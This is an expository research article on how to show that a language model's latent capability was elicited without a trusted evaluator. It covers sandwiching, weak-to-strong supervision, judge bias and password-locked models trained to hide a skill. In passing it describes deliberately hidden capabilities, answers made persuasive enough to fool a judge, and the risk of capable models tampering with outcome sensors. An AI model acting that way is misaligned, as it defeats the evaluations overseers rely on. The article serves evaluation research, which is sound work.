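# Showing that a language model's latent capability has been elicited when no trusted evaluator exists

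## What a latent capability is and how a gain is measured

Capability elicitation means getting a language model to do something it can do but doesn't do when simply asked. A much-discussed example from 2021 is health advice from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about illnesses, symptoms and remedies, plausibly enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But it was trained only to continue text in a likely way. A question about a rash looks like the start of a forum thread, and a likely continuation is a random internet user's reply, including the mistakes such a user would make.

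It is less clear than the example suggests whether GPT-3 already had the knowledge to give better advice. Sceptics at the time said it might have learned all the things people say about medicine without learning which were sound and which were nonsense. In that case, no rewording of the question would have helped, and somebody would have had to supply the truth from outside.

Developers now train GPT-3's successors to answer as assistants, but the gap between ability and default behaviour remains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that a model solved 34.5% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct on 96.2%. Some of those correct answers may be luck, but the model could evidently solve many problems that it usually got wrong.

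### Models, prompts and training

The model in that example was a base model, meaning its developers had trained it only to predict text and not yet as an assistant. Elicitation experiments often start from base models because later training has not yet closed the gap the experimenters want to study.

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt first gives several examples with answers. Such examples can help even when their answers are random. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave base models four examples with random labels. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 13 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.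 Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples probably helped by showing the models what kind of reply the task called for.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the numbers called weights that the model learned in earlier training. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with a response to imitate. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but without example responses to imitate. The model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

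A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read an answer such as "true" or "false" from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

### Eliciting and teaching

A latent capability is something a model can do with little or no further learning but does not do by default. Elicitation is any change of prompt, training or read-out that makes the model use a capability it already has. Teaching is training that gives the model a capability it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing elicitation as surfacing structure that is present in the model but hard to access, and teaching as adding structure that was missing. The paper also notes that behaviour alone may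 not show which has happened. Two models can have the same zero-shot score before training even though only one has the latent capability, and training can raise both scores.

The words "already has" in these definitions are hard to interpret. A language model assigns a nonzero probability to a great many strings, including correct answers to problems far beyond it, so a strict reading would count nearly everything as latent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within that set more reliable, while creation, which others call "teaching", enlarges the set.

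The drawback is that the boundary depends on the budget. An answer that appears once in 200 samples is accessible to someone who can draw a thousand, but practically out of reach for someone who draws one. Li and Liu accept this and offer the idea as a diagnostic aid, with no single agreed way to estimate it.

They also argue against treating supervised fine-tuning as bringing out old abilities and reinforcement learning as discovering new ones, because the training method does not determine which kind of gain it produces. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach a weaker one behaviour that it would never have produced. Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and when the penalty is strong, training mostly shifts probability among responses that the base model already gave. A rare but correct kind of answer becomes common and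 the benchmark score jumps, although the model could produce such answers before. Later sections cover tests that try to distinguish the two kinds of gain.

Elicitation cannot supply facts that the model lacks. Anthropic gives the example of a person with an idiosyncratic preference for poems about the sun. An unsupervised elicitation method, meaning one that uses no labels from outside the model, does no better than chance at predicting this preference. The model may be able to recognise a poem about the sun, but somebody has to provide the fact that this person likes them.

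### Two purposes of elicitation

A safety tester elicits capabilities to find out the most a model can do, for example whether it could help with a cyberattack. A low test score is weak reassurance if a better prompt or a little training would have raised it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have brought out latent capabilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release. According to Donoway and colleagues, it also matters to testers whether a dangerous ability is latent or absent, because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent one with very little data and computing power.

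The tester can usually check the model's answers, for example by running its code or comparing them with experts' answers, and can therefore use strong methods such as fine-tuning on the correct answers. To compare methods, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough, but activation steering, which alters a model's activations as it runs, failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the capability in the models they had built to be hardest to unlock. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

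The second purpose is to get the model's best work for a user or overseer on questions that nobody can mark. Examples of such users are the person asking GPT-3 about a rash and a company that receives a million lines of generated code that no employee can follow. Ordinary training on human feedback gets worse as the work gets harder to judge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites research in which models copied human mistakes or produced false claims that human raters scored highly. The paper compares unsupervised elicitation with training on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

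Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give a reason to think the overseer's task is possible. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted. If so, a supervisor who understands less than the model doesn't need to teach it anything new, only to elicit what it already knows. This argument rests on an intuition about what models learn in training, and it will be more convincing for some skills than for others.

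*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a broader reason for the same hope. It cites earlier research as evidence that base models have already learned strong capabilities and that further training adds little. Even if that is right, the overseer, unlike the tester, lacks the answer key that is normally needed to confirm that a method has worked.

### Baseline, ceiling and gap recovered

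Researchers measure an elicitation method on tasks where they do have golden labels, the answers that they treat as correct for a dataset. Besides the score of the method itself they need two reference points. The out-of-the-box baseline is the score of the unmodified model under a competent prompt. The ceiling is the score of the same model when researchers prompt it with golden labels or train it on them. The usual summary is the share of the distance between the two that the method covers:

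gap recovered = (method score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly before the method is applied, 75% after, and 80% after training on golden labels. The method gained 15 points out of a possible 20, so it recovered three quarters of the gap. The 20% of questions that the model still gets wrong after training on golden labels do not count against the method.

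Reporting only the 15-point gain would be simpler, but *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) explains that raw gains mislead when starting scores differ, because a skill that starts lower will climb further for the same effort. The paper instead divides the gain by the distance from the starting score to a perfect score, which in the example is 15/40, or 0.375. This fraction needs no ceiling experiment, but it treats every wrong answer as one the model might have got right. The ceiling is a more useful reference for judging elicitation because it gives at least an estimate of how much capability there was to elicit.

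The formula goes back to Burns and colleagues, who call the quantity "performance gap recovered". They fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and described their ceiling, a strong model fine-tuned on golden labels, as "everything the strong model knows". Their baseline is the weak supervisor's score. That suits their question of how far a strong model can outperform a weak supervisor, but it changes what the number means. If the weak supervisor in the example scores 50%, the same method recovers 25 points out of 30, or 0.83. A method that leaves the strong model at its out-of-the-box 60% would still get 0.33, even though a competent prompt achieves as much. With this baseline, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. They recovered nearly 80% when they added a term to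 the training objective that rewards confident predictions.

Other studies use different baselines and ceilings. For prompting methods, Canavan and colleagues use a zero-shot prompt as the baseline and a few-shot prompt with golden labels as the ceiling. For probes, they use a random probe and a probe trained on golden labels. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the gap between the base model and the fully fine-tuned model, and finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of it. Values of gap recovered from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same kind of baseline and ceiling.

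Even with fixed definitions, the zero-shot score and the ceiling are both measurements and can be wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues retested Gender, a dataset used in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They got a zero-shot score of about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original, and a ceiling of about 78%, compared with about 80%. They were not sure why, but suspected differences in prompt format. The gap between the two scores was about 3 points instead of 15. One extra point of accuracy adds about 0.07 to the fraction of the gap recovered when the gap is 15 points, but 0.33 when it is 3, so small errors can greatly change the result. Publishing the zero-shot, elicited and ceiling scores along with the ratio is safer.

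The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative value means the method made the model worse than the baseline. Values above 1 are possible because the ceiling is only what one procedure achieved with one set of labels, and another procedure may do slightly better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tested a model on questions about the opinions of people in different countries, using few-shot examples whose labels the method had inferred itself. The model scored 71.7%, against 71.2% when the same examples carried golden labels. This half-point difference is best treated as a tie, as it is in the paper.

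A high value on one model and task is weak evidence of a high value on others. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents searched for better ways to train a small strong model on the labels of a weaker one. Two human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents recovered 0.97 within five days. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to other tasks, it recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), describes a further trial of one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

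All of these figures require golden labels, both to set the ceiling and to score the method. Canavan and colleagues note that they grade every method on labels that would not exist for the tasks the methods are meant for.

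## Why proving a gain needs an evaluator the method does without

Canavan and colleagues could hardly have avoided grading their methods on labels that real users would not have. In steps, the problem is this:

1. Researchers want unsupervised elicitation for tasks that have no trusted evaluator, meaning no person, answer key or program whose verdicts they can rely on.
2. To claim that a method worked on such a task is to claim that the model's new outputs are better than its default ones.
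3. That comparison needs scores for both sets of outputs.
4. The scorer is either trustworthy or not.
5. If the scorer is trustworthy, the task has a trusted evaluator and is not one of the tasks in step 1.
6. If the scorer is not trustworthy, the scores prove nothing.
7. So nobody can prove that the method worked on a task of the kind it is for.

The conclusion follows from the steps, but some of them are too strong.

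### Testing the steps

Tasks of the kind in step 1 do exist. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing decisions about AI development to AI systems, which would then have to make sure that their successors also deserve that trust. This task is so open-ended that people could not check the outputs effectively. In many other cases, an evaluator exists but is expensive. A hospital that cannot afford to have doctors label 100,000 answers may still be able to pay them to grade 400, which is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. The argument doesn't apply to the hospital because it covers only tasks where no amount of money would buy a reliable verdict.

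Looking inside the model instead of scoring its outputs does not get around step 3, because the tool used to look inside takes the place of the scorer, and its users need a reason to trust it. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the source of the GPT-3 health example, suggests building tools that reveal why a model does what it does. Researchers could develop them on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, and see whether professional players learn to play better by using them. Financial analysts could later use the same tools on a model that picks stocks. They would trust the tools because the tools had already helped people play better Go, which anyone can check by counting wins.

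Steps 4 and 6 are the weakest, because trust in an evaluator comes in degrees. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the task was to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man, given that a woman wrote the other. Human annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right. Suppose no other evaluators had been available, and a method raised a model's accuracy from 65% to 80%. If the annotators' mistakes were independent of the model's, they would have agreed with the model on 53% of pairs before and 56% after. The 15-point gain in accuracy would have shown up as only a 3-point rise in agreement, but it would still have been detectable with enough pairs.

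That calculation needs to know how the evaluator errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) deals with the common case where the evaluator is another language model. Let θ be the true accuracy of the model under test, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of answers the judge accepts is then

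p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which can be solved for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the paper's example, where q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that is right half the time scores 0.60, and the correction brings this back to 0.50. But the paper estimates q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set with human labels, so it still needs a trusted evaluator, although for a smaller task.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose an elicitation method leaves accuracy at 50% but makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts half of them instead of 30%. The score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A tester who corrects it with the old error rates will report an accuracy of 67%, a gain of 17 points, even though accuracy did not change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than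 scoring one because the same calibration may not fit both. This warning applies to every claim of successful elicitation, since each one compares two versions of a model.

Knowing that a judge has a bias doesn't always help either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for a judge's preference for a style of presentation helped only where answers in that style didn't also tend to rank higher in the true ranking. On Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt, longer answers tended to rank higher in the reference ranking too, and correcting for length reduced the share of the top two answers that the procedure found from 0.58 to 0.52. Deciding whether to apply the correction therefore requires knowing something about the true scores.

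Step 6 should therefore say that an untrusted scorer can prove a gain only if its errors on these outputs are known well enough. On a task with no trusted evaluator, it is hard to see how anyone would know them. The conclusion still holds in a slightly weaker form. Assumptions about the scorer can support a claimed gain on such a task, but nobody can test those assumptions on the task itself.

### Three jobs for an evaluator

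In an elicitation experiment, an evaluator can supply the training signal, select among versions of the method (such as different prompts, settings or stopping points), and verify the final result. "Unsupervised" usually describes only the training signal, so a method trained without labels may still depend on them for selection and verification.

*Marginal Response Surface Elicitation for Zero-Label Tabular Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to classify the rows of a table without any labelled rows. The method receives the question and the unlabelled data, and neither its prompt nor any later step uses the labels. The experimenters use labels to divide the data, to choose four labelled examples for the rival methods, and to compute the scores. They set aside no further labelled data for validation. According to the paper, then, labels play no part in training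 the method or choosing its settings, but its results can't be verified without them.

Selection is easier to overlook. Canavan and colleagues tested probes that learn without labels, but they chose which layer of the model to read activations from by finding where one of these probes performed best on GSM8K, and measuring performance requires golden labels. Such probes also sort statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, so the researchers chose the orientation with the higher AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 has one of 0.8 when reversed, so one bit of information from the labels can turn a misleading probe into a good one.

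In practice, a user could probably settle the probe's orientation with a few obvious truths. This would require some outside labels and the assumption that the probe treats obvious and difficult truths alike. Choosing when to stop a run is harder. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the accuracy of a method's labels rose and then fell during a run. They declined to report the peak because a user without a good validation set would not know when to stop.

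A flawed evaluator can also make the wrong method look best. *Position* (2026) examines methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, which researchers grade by whether uncertain answers tend to be wrong. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so grading requires a threshold for how closely an answer must match the reference. Changing that threshold made the ranking of the methods unstable. Someone who uses an untrusted scorer to choose between elicitation methods runs a similar risk, even if every method improves on the default.

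Verification can also rely on an evaluator whose reliability is uncertain. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels. A reward model, which Anthropic had built to production standard for Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistant's responses. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. Chat and safety are the areas where it is hardest to tell whether the reward model is right, so this pattern may reflect a real strength of the assistant or a weakness in the reward model.

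### Testing on one task to learn about another

The circle closes only if the claim and the evidence concern the same task. A proof-of-concept experiment avoids this by running the method on a task that has an answer key, withholding the key from the method, and using it to score the result. Sandwiching, which gets its trusted verdicts from people more able than the model, has the same structure. The experiment supports a conclusion about an uncheckable task only with an added premise:

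- On task A, where the answers are known, the method improved on the model's default outputs.
- Task B, where nobody knows the answers, resembles task A in the respects that decide whether the method works.
- So the method will probably improve the model's outputs on task B.

The argument isn't circular, but it depends heavily on the second line. Cotra gives a reason to accept that line when the step from A to B is small, though the reason weakens as the step grows. If a technique has worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, and has never drawn on expert knowledge, there is no particular reason for it to fail when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

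The premise also cannot come from unlabelled data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider someone who knows how often each input and answer occur together in a labelled task, but only how often each input occurs in a new, unlabelled task. They prove that this person can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new task only if the assumptions about how the tasks differ are strong enough to determine how the right answers depend on the inputs in the new task. Estimating the accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

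Suppose, for example, that a crude checker accepts every long solution to a mathematics problem and rejects every short one. On the labelled task, half of the solutions are correct, and 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones are long, so the checker is right 75% of the time. On a new, unlabelled task, 80% of solutions are long, compared with 65% before. If long and short solutions are each as likely to be correct as before, the checker's accuracy is now about 73%. If instead correct and incorrect solutions are each as likely to be long as before, but more solutions are correct, its accuracy is 84%. The unlabelled solutions fit both assumptions equally well.

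Estimates of this kind can still work in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the model's confidence. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it on the labelled task equals the model's accuracy there. The share of answers above the same threshold on the new task is then their estimate of accuracy on that task. Across a range of image and text datasets, its errors were a quarter to a half the size of those from earlier methods. They also prove that the estimate must fail for some kinds of difference between tasks. Confidence may be an especially poor guide for elicited models, since Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested gave about the same confidence on political opinions as on mathematics.

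If the similarity premise is false, results on the new task may not reveal it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. They warn that in this case "the inadequacy of an unsupervised method may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". A method that misses the violations would produce the same reassuring reports as a working method applied to a system that had committed none.

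### Partial ways out

Some tasks have no answer key, but people can still judge the answers because checking is often easier than producing. A person who could not have written a program may still be able to tell that it gives the wrong result. An experimenter can then leave this person out of training and use their judgments only for verification. But checking loses this advantage as models improve. Cotra thinks AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. A person may also mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one.

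Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, for example, which shares rose over a year. Cotra suggests training one stock-picking model on what happened and comparing it with another trained on the judgements of analysts who have AI assistance. The first model would provide the ceiling that is otherwise missing. Waiting for outcomes takes time, and a fair test needs many of them because luck affects each one. The method also cannot help with consequences that nobody observes. Cotra would use outcomes to check a technique during research but is wary of relying on them entirely to train very capable models, since such models could eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that record the outcomes.

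A program can verify some outputs that no human can. The rules of Go determine who has won even when no human understands the moves, and training on that result is enough to bring out AlphaGo Zero's full ability without human judgement. For most of the tasks that motivate unsupervised elicitation, such as giving advice, nobody can write such a program. A partial check may still be possible. If a model prefers answer A to answer B when asked one way and B to A when asked the other way, a program can detect the contradiction without knowing which answer is better. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that got every preference backwards would be just as consistent as one that got them all right.

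### Something elicited, or everything

"The method worked" can mean that it elicited some of the model's latent capability or all of it, and the two claims need different evidence. The weaker claim only requires that the method beat a competent out-of-the-box baseline on held-out data by more than chance would explain, and that the gain not come from teaching the model something new. We don't need to know the most the model could achieve, and one successful method is enough to establish the claim for that task.

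The stronger claim is that no other prompt, training or read-out would have got more out of the model. A ceiling only estimates that limit, and it can rise with more training data. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on all the golden labels available for GSM8K and Alpaca, a set of paired assistant responses. This gave them more than ten times as many examples as the original experiments, and the ceiling rose by about 10 points. The label-free methods they tested gained less from the larger training sets, in most cases nothing, and some fell to an accuracy of about 50–55%. A method that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% has recovered the whole gap if the ceiling is 80%, but only two thirds of it if the ceiling is 90%.

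The remaining third may not have been latent, because training on ten times as many labels could have taught the model something it lacked. In that case, the higher ceiling overstates how much capability there was to elicit. A ceiling can also be too low, so that a method matches it and still leaves some of the capability unused.

A user can be content with an improvement even if the model could have done better. A safety tester who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to show something close to the stronger claim that the model can't do better. With an answer key, the tester can report how many different methods failed and how much effort went into each. These failures make a missed capability less likely but still possible.

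Without an answer key, we can't establish even an approximate ceiling. Cotra asks how anyone could verify that a model is "doing the best it can do to help" on a task where it surpasses every human and there is "no reference model trained on a ground truth signal". One of her tentative answers is to train two versions of the model, one on feedback from experts and one on feedback from ordinary people, giving both groups the best available AI assistance. If the assistance makes up for the difference in expertise, the two models should behave alike. A difference between them would suggest that at least one group had failed to get the best out of the model. Agreement is harder to interpret, since both groups could have missed the same thing, especially if they had relied on the same assistants.

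## Choosing a test case whose answers are known but withheld

A proof-of-concept experiment needs a source of right answers, a supervisor who lacks them, and a way to keep the supervisor from getting them. Researchers have set this up in three main ways. In sandwiching, experts know the answers while people with less expertise supervise the model. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model supervises instead of those people. In password-locking, researchers train a model to hide a skill they know it has unless it is given a password, then try to recover the skill without the password.

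| Design | Who knows the truth | Who supervises the model | What the method must do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Experts, or an answer key in their place | People less able than the model | Anything the experts contribute |
| Weak-to-strong | An answer key | A smaller, weaker model | The key, except through what the weak model learned from it |
| Password-locking | An answer key | The tester, who may have few or no good answers | The password |

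### Sandwiching

Cotra's 2021 recipe for sandwiching is to find a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and then find a way for the less able group to reproduce the more able group's judgements. In one of her examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to get a model to the same standard. In another, the experts are fluent in English and French, while the other group knows only one of the languages and has perhaps just a dictionary for the other. Cotra expected the less able group to need help, such as models that explain technical terms, or a way to divide a hard judgement among many people.

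The experts train one model to provide the ceiling, but their knowledge must not reach the other model. In a comment on the proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that the experts and their data must stay completely out of that second model's training. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed this more. Expert knowledge can easily slip in, for example through labelling instructions that a specialist drafted. The resulting model might be excellent, but nobody could repeat the method on a task that has no experts. The condition has to apply only to what people add after pretraining, because a model like GPT-3 has already been trained on a great deal of text written by doctors.

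Wentworth also gave an 80% probability that no solution to the sandwiching problem would carry over between domains without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that people had put little effort into the problem, and that it could be anywhere between fairly easy and very hard. Wentworth answered that ordinary business already provides much evidence on very similar problems. A business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together have all the necessary knowledge between them, yet he expects an owner who also knows the law to write a much better one. If Wentworth is right, a success in one domain probably depends on something particular to that domain, so a convincing experiment would have to cover several.

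Published criteria for sandwiching projects cover four points:

- A trusted metric, based on experts or another source of truth, shows whether the project succeeded.
- The model is capable of doing better than the people who label its training data. Researchers can check this by training a copy directly on the trusted metric.
- Ordinary training on the labellers' feedback falls well short of the best possible score, and does so because the feedback rewards the wrong things, not because the model lacks ability. Ideally, a larger model would do no better.
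- The researchers have a simple idea for improving on ordinary training.

To make labellers less able than the model, researchers can choose people without the relevant expertise, or restrict what the labellers see and how long they may think. Restrictions are easier to arrange but make the experiment more artificial. In an example given with the criteria, a model answers questions about a long document, while each labeller sees only about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of it. The example scores 5 out of 5 for its metric, because people who read the whole document can mark the answers. It scores 3 for the model's advantage over the labellers, partly because that advantage is artificial and partly because many questions depend on a single short passage. It scores 2 for room to improve, because a model trained on short documents might already handle long ones.

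Sandwiching needs a trusted metric, which is hard to reconcile with Cotra's preference for tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, where no program can score the output. It works best where experts differ from non-experts in what they know rather than in what they want, so it may not work at all on moral questions. Another commenter on the proposal imagined labellers who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly favour abortion rights. Neither group is necessarily mistaken in the way that a non-programmer can be mistaken about a program, so a method that turned one group's answers into the other's would not be evidence of elicitation.

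### An early sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a relaxed version of the design on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and the researchers allowed five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could question the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, however they liked but could not retrain it.

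Five people worked on each set. Each of them answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Because the assisted questions came first, any benefit from practice would have made the model look less helpful than it was. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
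| Model, zero-shot | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

One person using the model beat the best model-only method by about 10 points on both sets. With 100 questions, a combined vote has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. On MMLU, four unaided people voting together did as well as the best model-only method, so the group was hardly less able than the model.

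Bowman and colleagues take the improvement as initial evidence that the model could do more than it did by default. But some of the gain may have come from the people. On MMLU, a person alone and the model alone each got 57.2% of the questions right. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 82%. Someone with good judgement about when to believe the model could therefore reach 75% without getting anything from the model that a simple prompt wouldn't.

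The participants' notes suggest that they got more out of the model. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text. But the researchers scored the participants and the model as a team, so the experiment can't separate their contributions. A cleaner test would fine-tune the model on the team's answers and then score the model alone on new questions.

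The experiment also departed from Cotra's design in ways that matter to anyone copying it. It used answer keys instead of experts, and no experts trained a model, so there was no true ceiling. The expert figures in the table come from elsewhere. The MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

Showing participants the correct answer after each question was a more serious departure. The answers were not used to train the model, but they helped people choose among ways of questioning it. Bowman and colleagues showed the answers to encourage participants to explore different strategies. They acknowledge that this removes a central difficulty, which is recognising without any answers when a method is reliable enough to use. The effect was probably small, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between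 the first and second halves of the assisted work.

The table also leaves out one participant from each set. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84% without help, while the others averaged 57%, and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both outperformed the model, so neither fit the role of a less able supervisor. Bowman and colleagues concede that leaving them out makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless. Testing candidates on separate questions before the experiment would avoid excluding anyone afterwards.

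Without an answer key, participants would have only their own confidence to judge their answers by, and it was unreliable. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% of the time on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and they knew too little to check them.

### A weak model as the supervisor

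Because experiments with people are slow, Sam Bowman's *Artificial Sandwiching*, also from 2022, considers replacing the less expert people with a weak model, so that researchers can try out a method quickly before adapting it for humans. A commenter objected that this could leave out the most interesting part of sandwiching, which is conveying what a person wants to a model more capable than that person. To keep that part, the commenter suggested giving the weak model a goal in a hidden prompt, letting it interact with the stronger model, and then checking whether the stronger model fulfilled that goal.

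In 2023, Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, built a large study around a weak supervisor. For each task they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on golden labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. These weak labels included the small model's mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on golden labels to set the ceiling.

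The student is never trained on golden labels, but its supervisor is, and the supervisor's labels pass some of that information to the student. The design therefore suits studies of how a model learns from flawed supervision, but not tests of unsupervised elicitation.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, though by how much depended heavily on the task. This result isn't obvious, because with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover none of the gap.

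The first group of tasks were 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers converted into questions with two possible answers. Even with a very weak supervisor, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess.

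The worst results came from preference modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies a human rater would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Part of the difficulty may come from the golden labels, which here are human opinions. A student that correctly disagreed with a mistaken rater would be marked wrong. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and preference results as an open question.

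The best remedy also varied by task, so an experimenter who had tested only one kind of task would have recommended a remedy that did little or nothing on another. On language tasks, the term that rewards confident predictions worked best. It helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and slightly hurt smaller students. In chess, it helped to go through models of intermediate size, each trained on labels from the one before, but this helped little on language tasks and not at all in preference modelling. There, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the raters' verdicts, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points.

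These shares all use the supervisor's score as the baseline, and they don't by themselves show that the student drew on what it already knew. Burns and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that it did. First, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded copying. Second, probes trained on golden labels reached 72% accuracy on average when applied to the original large model, and 78% after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on golden labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations.

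Later work suggests that the supervisor does more than prompt the student to use knowledge it already has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) addresses how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. The paper attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. If the student were right only where the supervisor was also right, choosing between their answers could never give more than 70%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions. The paper measures how similar the models in each of 12 pairs are before training, using 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, to test whether similarity predicts the gain.

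On this explanation, the large model improved partly because the small model taught it something new, learned from golden labels. Experimenters who want to claim elicitation should therefore record which questions each model could answer beforehand, then check how much of the gain falls on questions that only the small model got right.

Researchers still use the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and the same formula, and Anthropic's automated researchers worked on the same problem in 2026. The 2023 scores are mainly of historical interest, since they describe particular models, the largest being GPT-4.

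Burns and colleagues also worried that their language tasks might be too easy, because the models' pretraining text probably contained similar questions with people's answers. Abilities that no human had demonstrated in that text could be harder to elicit. For a cleaner test, the researchers used image models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised these models, and they significantly outperformed it. This is only a proof of concept, but it shows how an experimenter can choose a strong model whose pretraining contained no answers to the task.

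### A capability hidden on purpose

In both sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments, researchers can only estimate what the model is capable of. They know much more if they hide the capability themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this by training models on two kinds of example:

training set = {(problem, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + problem + password, strong answer)}

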